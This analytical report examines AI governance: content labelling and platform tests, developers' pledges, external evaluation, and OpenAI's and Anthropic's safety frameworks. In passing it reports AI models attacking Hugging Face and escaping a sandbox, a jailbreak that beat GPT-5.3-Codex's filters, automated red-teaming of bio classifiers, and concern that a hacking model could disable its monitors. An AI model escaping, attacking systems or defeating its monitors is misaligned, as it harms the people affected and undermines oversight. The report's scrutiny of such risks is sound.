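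Adobe more plausibly went beyond the rules, because it helped start C2PA in 2021, before both the pledge and the Act. Its customers include photographers and designers, who may want proof that a picture is their own work, so Adobe may have had a commercial reason that has little to do with its reputation for safety. Leica, a camera maker that also sells to photographers, released the first consumer camera with built-in credentials in October 2023.

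Developers also benefit from marks that the public never hears about. Models can get worse when they train on AI-generated images, and hidden marks help developers filter those images out of their training data. Companies that own social networks or search engines can use the marks to keep AI-generated material from swamping their services. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig suggest that such interests may be the main reason large companies mark their images.

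The same companies were much less willing to add a mark that people could see. Only nine of the 50 generators put a visible label on their pictures, and only two of the ten companies with their own models did. Five of the nine let users remove it, in some cases by paying for a subscription. Unlike a hidden mark, a visible label spoils the picture for the customer, but a developer can announce either in a press release. Concern for reputation would explain why developers announce their marks better than it explains why they choose hidden ones.

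### What reaches the viewer?

Researchers have tested platforms by posting AI-generated files and checking whether the platforms labelled them. Indicator did this twice and reported the second test in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. The Washington Post and Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues ran smaller tests.

| Test | Sample | What the platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% of posts |
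| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | One platform labelled it |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files from ten tools on four platforms, 59 uploads in all | Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

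The Washington Post confirmed that a synthetic video had valid credentials before posting it to eight platforms, all of which removed them. Only YouTube told viewers the video was synthetic, in a description they had to click to open. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, all sat on C2PA's steering committee. Membership of C2PA was mostly symbolic for platforms at the time of the first Indicator test, in which Google and Meta regularly failed to label pictures from their own AI tools.

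Labelling improved in 2026, most of all on Instagram. In March, Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 items, all made with tools from Google, Meta or OpenAI. In September, it labelled all five files from those three companies. Five files are very few, but the change is too large to be luck. The EU's marking duty began to apply between the two tests, and platforms may have been preparing for it. There are other possible explanations. Indicator is an American publication and the second team worked in the Netherlands and Switzerland, so Instagram may label more strictly in Europe. YouTube had also introduced an AI detection system in May.

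These tests used fresh files with their marks intact, but people who want to deceive can remove the marks or use a tool that adds none. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026, using search terms such as "war", "police" and "trump" as well as terms about AI. Three of the researchers examined a random sample of 500 by hand. The sample included 43 deepfakes found through searches on the risky subjects, and only 14 of these (33%) carried one of the platform's AI labels. With so few posts, the true rate for such searches could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly half. The researchers also counted a post as artificial only if they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Half of the deepfakes with known viewing figures had been watched at least 160,000 times.

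Viewers may not see a label even when a platform applies one. In the full collection, 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and 18% of those on YouTube appeared only in the post's description.

A platform can truthfully report a very large number of labels and still miss much of its AI-generated content. According to the marketing company Make Influence, TikTok says it has labelled more than three billion videos. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many AI-generated videos people posted. The research group AI Forensics examined TikTok search results in 2025 and found that only about half of the AI-generated content had a label, and that the people who posted the content had added most of those labels.

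### Why the marks get lost

A viewer sees an automatic label only if the developer marks the file, the mark survives the upload, the platform reads it, and the platform displays a label. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, viewers would see a label on 41% of AI-generated pictures. Marking every file would raise the figure only to 51%. The other three steps depend on other companies, which have different customers and costs.

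Platforms commonly strip metadata, including content credentials, from uploads to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy. They also have a commercial reason to be slow to fix this, because several studies cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that people engage less with posts labelled as AI-generated. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. The data then helps the platform sort its content but isn't shown to viewers.

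Companies also use incompatible marks. Meta AI records a picture's origin in a metadata field from an older press-photography standard. In the March test, Instagram recognised some of these pictures, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. TikTok labelled a Meta picture in September but missed both of OpenAI's files in the same test, even though they carried valid C2PA credentials and TikTok had joined C2PA's steering committee in July. Kling, a Chinese generator, uses a metadata field named "AIGC", which C2PA's checking tool couldn't read. Platforms labelled only one of the seven Kling uploads, so viewers elsewhere may not see a label even when a file carries a mark that satisfies one country's law.

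This division of labour lets companies easily earn credit for labelling, with little risk of losing it. OpenAI can advertise that every Sora video has credentials, and TikTok can advertise that it reads them. If a viewer still sees no label, each company can blame the other, and few people will notice the failure unless somebody runs an audit. C2PA resembles the clubs that Potoski and Prakash describe, whose members share a good reputation. It has a programme that certifies products against its technical specifications, but a platform can be a member without showing credentials to anyone.

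Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, the press industry body behind the older standard, thinks the obstacle is motivation. He told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" if they choose to prioritise it. His claim is plausible for reading intact marks, since different platforms already do different parts of the job. TikTok attaches credentials to files when it labels them, and X puts its AI labels where users can see them. His claim is less plausible for files whose marks someone has deliberately removed, because detecting those requires software that analyses the picture itself, which will sometimes label a real photograph as fake.

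Partial labelling can also mislead people. Some studies reviewed by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that labelling some posts makes people more likely to believe AI-generated posts that aren't labelled. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that people would be deterred from removing credentials only if viewers treated missing credentials as suspicious, which would require genuine photographs to have credentials too. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has similarly argued for "fingerprinting real media", according to *Dream machine* (2026). Camera and phone makers would have to cooperate, as well as AI developers and platforms, and for years most genuine photographs would still lack credentials.

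*Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026, the day the EU's grace period ended, that Instagram was making creators more responsible for labelling AI-generated images and videos. This could help with people who forget to disclose AI use, but those who intend to deceive have no reason to comply. California's rule, due to start in January 2027, instead forbids large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data where keeping it is technically feasible.

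## Have developers kept their pledges to test models and report the results?

Outsiders usually learn how a developer tested a model only from what the developer publishes. The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments promised to red-team their models and report publicly on them. The White House did not set up a system to check whether they did.

### Scoring the White House pledge

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the commitments by July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company red-teams its models internally, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on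 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. The average ranges from 52% to 54% across versions of the paper, and is 53.3% in the results section of the final version.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and audio | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
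| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with major social problems | 35% |
| Encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

The highest average score, for marking image and audio output, is inflated because a company that makes no image or audio models got full credit. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

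The score for public reporting doesn't show how much disclosure varied by subject. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps advertise them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations.

Seven companies documented internal red-teaming and eight documented external red-teaming. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their tests covered every kind of risk in the pledge, which lists biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication, and harms to society such as bias.

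The final paper gives two average scores for the security of model weights, 17% and 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the text but 100% in a table in an earlier copy of the paper. The lower average fits the paper's statement that 11 companies scored zero.

### What the scores can't tell us

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company could have done the work without reporting it. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, included a promise to publish. Companies also have a good reason not to publish details of their security, since describing how they protect their model weights could help a thief. But Wang and colleagues point out that every security indicator was met by at least one company, so others could probably disclose more with little risk.

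Companies have less excuse for not reporting their red-teaming. Under the public reporting pledge, reports should include the safety evaluations a company conducted, so a company that tested a model thoroughly but published nothing could still have fallen short on reporting.

The pledge didn't cover every model. For companies that signed in July 2023, it covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4, and for those that signed in September, only models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model without checking whether the pledge covered it. A company that had released no models covered by the pledge could therefore score zero on red-teaming without breaking its promise.

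A positive score can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them, and on a yes-or-no indicator, a week of testing earns the same credit as six months. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower said the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

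Transformer also quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work. In 2024 he thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for instance, all paid outsiders to report security flaws, but their programmes excluded jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards. These programmes arguably still met the pledge because its wording was vague.

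The study measures whether companies delivered what they promised, not whether the promise changed what they did. Adobe received a full score for marking AI-generated content, but it had helped start the C2PA standard in 2021, two years before it signed the pledge. If every signatory had been like Adobe, the scores could have been just as high without any pledge.

Selection is as much of a problem here as in the chemical industry, though it may work in the opposite direction. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the deadline, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. The first group also includes most of the largest developers, which have more staff to test models and write reports. As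 with the Seoul commitments, so many leading developers signed that researchers have few similar non-signatories to compare them with.

### How testers examine a model before release

Internal red-teamers work for the developer and can start while a model is still in training. They might try to get it to explain how to produce a pathogen, to break into a computer network or to copy itself to another server. External testers are usually specialists, either in a subject like biology or in evaluating AI. They are less likely to share the developer's blind spots and have less to gain from a quick release, but they normally have much less access.

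An evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows how limited an external test can be. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested the model through ordinary customer access on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested before, so METR couldn't use these tasks to find the upper limit of its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement relied partly on how earlier models had improved and on a little extra information from Anthropic, so the check was not fully independent of the developer.

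In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic explains that it gives outside cybersecurity testers models with weaker safeguards, which customers don't get. It does this because a model that refuses to write malware may still be capable of writing it.

According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), external testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for months. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in development, so a test of the final version would have come too late to prevent the attack. Testers who see only the model also can't judge the procedures around it, such as any monitoring of what it does inside the company. Apollo had a commercial interest in this argument, because it evaluates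 models and was preparing to offer the deeper kind of evaluation it recommends, but the Hugging Face attack supports the argument.

Neither the White House commitments nor SB 53 sets a minimum testing time. Time matters most for finding rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 attempts. A tester who has time for 1,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, while one who makes 30,000 has a 95% chance. In either case, the developer can truthfully announce that outside experts tested the model. A developer that cares mainly about its reputation therefore has more reason to hire testers than to give them enough time.

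### Late and missing system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, published with the model. If the card comes out weeks late, people use the model for weeks before outsiders can check how the developer tested it.

Several times in 2025, developers released AI systems without publishing a system card or model card at the same time. OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February and published its system card on 25 February. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March as an "experimental" model and published a short model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and its model card on 20 August. OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1, which it released in April, because it didn't consider the model to be at the frontier.

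Whether these developers broke a promise depends on what they had signed. xAI never signed the 2023 White House commitments, so publishing Grok 4's model card late didn't breach them. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 fits the wording of the pledge, which covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier. Google has a weaker defence, because it had signed and was presenting Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model. But the public reporting pledge set no deadline, so even Google could argue that it kept the pledge by eventually publishing its report.

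SB 53 has since made such reports compulsory for models above its computing threshold. Epoch AI's estimates put Grok 4 above it, so a six-week delay like xAI's would now probably break the law in California. Publishing a report on time therefore no longer exceeds the legal minimum for these models. A developer can still exceed it by, for example, reporting tests that went badly.

### A red-teaming goal met early

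Anthropic set itself a more demanding target than any pledge had required. On 24 February 2026, it rewrote its safety policy and began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. One goal was to build "world-class" internal red-teaming by 1 January 2027. Meeting it required an automated system that produced more substantial findings than the company's bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses.

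On 19 October Anthropic said it had met the goal. Between April and September it had run bounties on its biological weapons classifiers, which are filters that try to block dangerous requests and answers. It then had the automated system attack three generations of these filters, using eight questions from the bounties. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 contests and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

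This is impressive, but narrower than the goal's name suggests. All 24 contests concerned biological weapons filters, and a system good at getting past them may be worse at finding other dangers, such as a model that deceives its developer. The contests also used the same eight questions three times, so the 24 results are not independent. Anthropic chose the test and judged the outcome itself, and it had not yet published a detailed account when it declared success.

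No law or pledge required Anthropic to automate its red-teaming, so the work went beyond both. Reputation may have played a part. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic says falling short of its roadmap goals would "reflect poorly" on it, which makes embarrassment the main penalty for failure. But a system that does months of work in two days is useful even without publicity, because it is quicker than a bounty and lets the company fix holes in its filters before attackers find them.

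Anthropic can also change its goals. In May it moved the deadline for one security project from 15 May to 30 September to work on other security improvements first. On the day it announced its red-teaming success, it retired a goal on alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. It admitted that it had red-teamed its alignment arguments less extensively than planned. These admissions make its report of success more believable, since a company interested only in good publicity would have had little reason to list them on the same page.

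### Evaluators with employee-like access

Anthropic has gone further beyond ordinary practice by embedding evaluators in the company. Amodei committed to admitting them in September 2026, and on 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

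METR had started work before the public commitment. Its staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

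The terms were better than those for Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published two weeks earlier. That review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Under the newer terms, Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could tell readers that it had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the missing information.

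METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety concern as well as a commercial one, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check the evidence themselves.

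The arrangement did produce a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research. METR may not have prompted the announcement, since the company had already warned investors that it was close. But METR could hardly have formed its view from a test like the one it gave Mythos 5, because whether the models have crossed the threshold depends partly on how Anthropic's own researchers use them.

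In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that it is not. METR has too few staff, Gyges wrote, and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. Some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also houses some of those companies' staff. METR discloses these connections, but Gyges thinks they would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing the company.

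METR's later reports weaken the criticism about independence, because they contain a conclusion that Anthropic can't have found convenient in the month it went public. The criticism about authority still stands, because METR can't delay a release and nothing in these terms would stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement after a report it disliked.

Accenture may have a harder time showing that it is independent. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture earns money by helping businesses use AI, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. The announcement also acknowledges that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report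 it.

Giving outside evaluators employee-like access clearly exceeds what SB 53 requires. It exceeds Anthropic's pledges by less. The EU's Code of Practice already generally required outside evaluators, and Anthropic committed to working with outside auditors or evaluators when it signed the White House Accord later in September. The voluntary part is mainly how much the evaluators can see.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

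OpenAI also asked METR to investigate the attack on Hugging Face and let it look inside the company. METR published a detailed report in late August. Within about five weeks, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that partly concerned contact with METR.

OpenAI said the three had committed a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no more detail about what the three had done.

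The researchers deny mishandling information. Korbak reported being told that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. The researchers' open letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

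Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the company's rules allowed. The two accounts are also partly compatible. A developer has legitimate secrets, and an employee could break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to help an evaluator. OpenAI could also have enforced a vague rule more strictly because it disliked what the evaluator was learning.

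Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make outside evaluation less effective. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that OpenAI's communications about the case "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". METR relied on interviews as well as documents at Anthropic, and an evaluator at OpenAI would need staff there to be just as willing to talk. If they don't know which conversations could get them fired, their safest choice is to say as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that fear without revealing secrets by publishing the rules on what staff may tell an evaluator.

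## How far do frontier safety frameworks exceed the law, and are they followed?

Testing a model makes it safer only if the developer acts on the results. The developer's frontier safety framework should settle in advance how it will respond to them. OpenAI and Anthropic each have two such documents, one written for regulators and an older, voluntary policy. Comparing the two shows where each company has promised more than the law requires.

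### How a framework works

A framework's four main parts are a capability threshold, tests, safeguards and a decision-maker. OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how they work together for cyberattacks.

A capability threshold describes what a model must be able to do before it needs extra safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

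Tests estimate whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes tests of this coding model on hacking puzzles, web applications with real vulnerabilities, and 15 simulated network attacks. The model succeeded at least once in 12 of the 15 simulations, compared with eight for its predecessor. The simulated networks lacked the defenders and clutter of real ones, so these results didn't prove that the model had reached the High threshold. OpenAI treated it as High anyway because it couldn't rule that out.

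A High rating for cyberattacks requires OpenAI to protect the model from theft, prevent customers from misusing it, and guard against the model misbehaving when staff use it on a large scale. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful requests and had another AI model monitor conversations. The UK AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours to find a single message that could get past these defences. With up to 200 attempts per request, the message worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests.

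The decision-maker must then judge whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends a decision, and the chief executive or a delegate makes it. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The advisory group found the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex sufficient, and OpenAI argued that it could still detect people who got past the first defences. That may be right, but a promise of "sufficient" safeguards depends heavily on who judges them.

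The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) describes an officer at Anthropic with defined duties for carrying out the company's policy, but at another developer it was unclear which leadership team was responsible.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet "baseline legal requirements". It is the company's designated framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU's Code of Practice. Its highest tier for cyberattacks has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold in OpenAI's voluntary policy. The two documents differ more in which harms and models they cover, and in what OpenAI must do once a model reaches a threshold.

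| Subject | Document written for the law | Voluntary document | Which goes further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Legal |
| Harmful manipulation | Included | Excluded | Legal |
| AI that improves itself | Part of loss of control | A category of its own, with measurable thresholds | Voluntary |
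| Models covered | Models that meet the legal definitions | Frontier models planned for release, and major agents even if only staff use them | Voluntary |
| Model at the highest tier | No deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Voluntary |
| Internal use of a model good at cyberattacks | No specific safeguard tied to the tier | Safeguards against misbehaviour by the model | Voluntary |
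| Competitor with weaker safeguards | No exception | OpenAI may relax its own safeguards under certain conditions | Legal |
| Safety incidents | Investigation, and reports to authorities where required | No comparable procedure | Legal |
| Changes to the document | Important changes and reasons published within 30 days | Review at least once a year | Legal |

The promise to halt development is the most demanding commitment found only in the voluntary document. A dangerous model can do harm before its release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, so refusing to deploy it isn't always enough. The legal document permits continued development and internal use when the remaining risk is acceptable, but it doesn't explicitly require OpenAI to stop when the risk is too high. The halt promise therefore exceeds what SB 53 requires, but it adds little to OpenAI's earlier Seoul pledge not to develop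 or deploy a model whose risks stayed above the company's threshold.

The legal document covers much smaller disasters than the voluntary one. An attack that killed 200 people would meet its definition of severe harm but fall far below the voluntary document's. OpenAI says it set the higher threshold to concentrate on the worst risks, and that its other safety work covers lesser ones.

OpenAI's legal document also covers a risk that the company chose to leave out of its voluntary policy. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework because it thought the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm. The legal document covers it because European rules name harmful manipulation as a risk. But OpenAI doesn't commit to much there. It calls its approach "exploratory", lists no capability tiers, and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand.

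### Anthropic's two frameworks

In December 2025, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it describes as its compliance document for SB 53 and other regulations. It says its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and reflects what it considers best practice. The voluntary policy covers fewer risks. The table compares Anthropic's summaries of the compliance framework with the thresholds in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July.

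| Risk | Compliance framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Covered | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | No threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Covered | No threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | Covered | No threshold |
| Sabotage and loss of control | Covered | A threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings |
| Automated research | Not listed in the summaries | One threshold |

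In an account of its pledges, Anthropic says its compliance framework covers harmful manipulation. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is narrower because Anthropic reserves it for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and addresses legal definitions in other documents.

Anthropic has acted on the risk of cyberattacks even though its July policy sets no threshold for them. California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes tests in which the company's Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic first gave the model only to selected companies and infrastructure organisations, so that they could repair their software. Judging Anthropic by the July policy alone would miss this precaution, which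 looks like one of its most expensive.

The Responsible Scaling Policy goes beyond the law mostly through disclosure and outside checks. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models and explains why it thinks their benefits justify their risks. Anthropic must tell readers about each passage it removes and show the complete report to at least 200 employees. About once a year, it must also pay a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. SB 53 requires neither the annual check nor outside review of a company's risk assessments.

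Some of these duties grow as models improve. Anthropic has to obtain an outside review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. The company defines "highly capable" by its threshold for automated AI research. It can't stop the reviewers from publishing criticism, but they have to keep its confidential information private.

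The policy is much less demanding about when to stop. Anthropic recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry but doesn't commit to following them on its own. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it can't make a strong case that the model is safe, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. OpenAI's promise to halt has no such condition, although a separate clause on competitors would let it relax its safeguards. We can't rank the two voluntary policies on a single scale because Anthropic commits to more outside scrutiny and OpenAI commits to a broader halt.

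### Why do frameworks that exceed the law get low marks?

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in established safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify risks, decide how much risk to accept, reduce it, and assign responsibility.

The 12 companies' scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. It would still have missed almost half the marks, because on some criteria none of the 12 scored well.

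Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified. They usually started from a fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Five months later, OpenAI promised in its legal document to keep the remaining risk within "acceptable levels" but gave no figure.

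A framework can score low and still exceed the law, because 100% represents a thorough system of risk management and SB 53 requires much less. If a framework that scored 10% were enough to comply with the statute, one that scored 34% would be well above the legal minimum and still lack two-thirds of what SaferAI looked for. The company that wrote it could truthfully advertise that it exceeded the law, even though its framework was weak.

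SaferAI's percentages also depend on how it weighted the criteria, and they measure companies' written commitments rather than their conduct. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview wouldn't raise its score unless its framework contained a matching commitment, while a company could score highly for promises it later broke. The scores predate OpenAI's legal document and Anthropic's rewritten policy, so they don't apply to either.

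A newer assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates nine leading developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to stop development near certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A long framework can lose its most demanding promise and still keep most of its text, so a rating based on many criteria may barely change.

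### Missed deadlines at xAI and Anthropic

Some of the clearest breaches were missed deadlines, which outsiders can check without judging how dangerous a model is. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed. xAI published the final version in August. The draft applied only to future models, so xAI had arguably also fallen short of its Seoul pledge, which required a framework by February.

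xAI faced no fine, since SB 53 had not yet taken effect. California later acted against the company over something else. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over sexualised images generated by its chatbot, Grok.

In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic listed several requirements it had not fully met, and the list is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have underestimated its abilities. In one area, the tests weren't designed to provide the safety margin that the policy called for.

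Anthropic judged that these lapses posed little risk. It then changed the policy to allow six months between tests instead of three, arguing that hurried tests were worse. That may be true, but the change also made the company's own deadlines easier to meet. The incomplete tests were the more serious problem, since a dangerous model might have passed them, and outsiders would have had trouble discovering the gaps if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

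### Did OpenAI break its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex?

A more serious dispute began within a week of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of lacking some of the safeguards its Preparedness Framework required. If so, OpenAI probably also broke SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

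The missing safeguards were those against misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The framework requires these safeguards for large-scale internal use of any model rated High for cyberattacks. A model that is good at hacking might be able to disable the systems OpenAI uses to monitor it.

OpenAI replied that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

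The framework gives OpenAI's interpretation some support. In its table of risks and safeguards, the risk column describes how a High model could escape control "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is presumably why OpenAI wanted the safeguards. But the safeguard column requires them for large-scale internal use without mentioning autonomy, so The Midas Project's interpretation is closer to the text. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had also treated cybersecurity as the only category that triggered this kind of safeguard. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote in an X post quoted by Nolan that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

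In practice, the two interpretations are closer than they seem. Under the framework, one way to show that a model is safe to use internally is to show that it can't act autonomously, so OpenAI could have met even the stricter interpretation with good evidence of this. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether OpenAI had to show that the model lacked autonomy, or could skip the safeguards until someone showed that the model had it.

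OpenAI's evidence was weak. The company acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on other tests as substitutes. It monitored internal use of the model, but not in real time, and conceded that this monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. If the Midas Project has read the framework correctly, the system card is strong evidence of a breach.

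Outside tests gave mixed results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, but the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by the security company Irregular. OpenAI could reasonably have doubted that the model had long-range autonomy, but it could hardly have ruled it out. The company had applied the stricter rating for hacking because of the same kind of doubt.

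Anthropic handled a similar uncertainty more cautiously that week. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the analysis its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. The report went beyond Anthropic's formal policy, but the company had already promised to publish such reports when it launched an earlier model.

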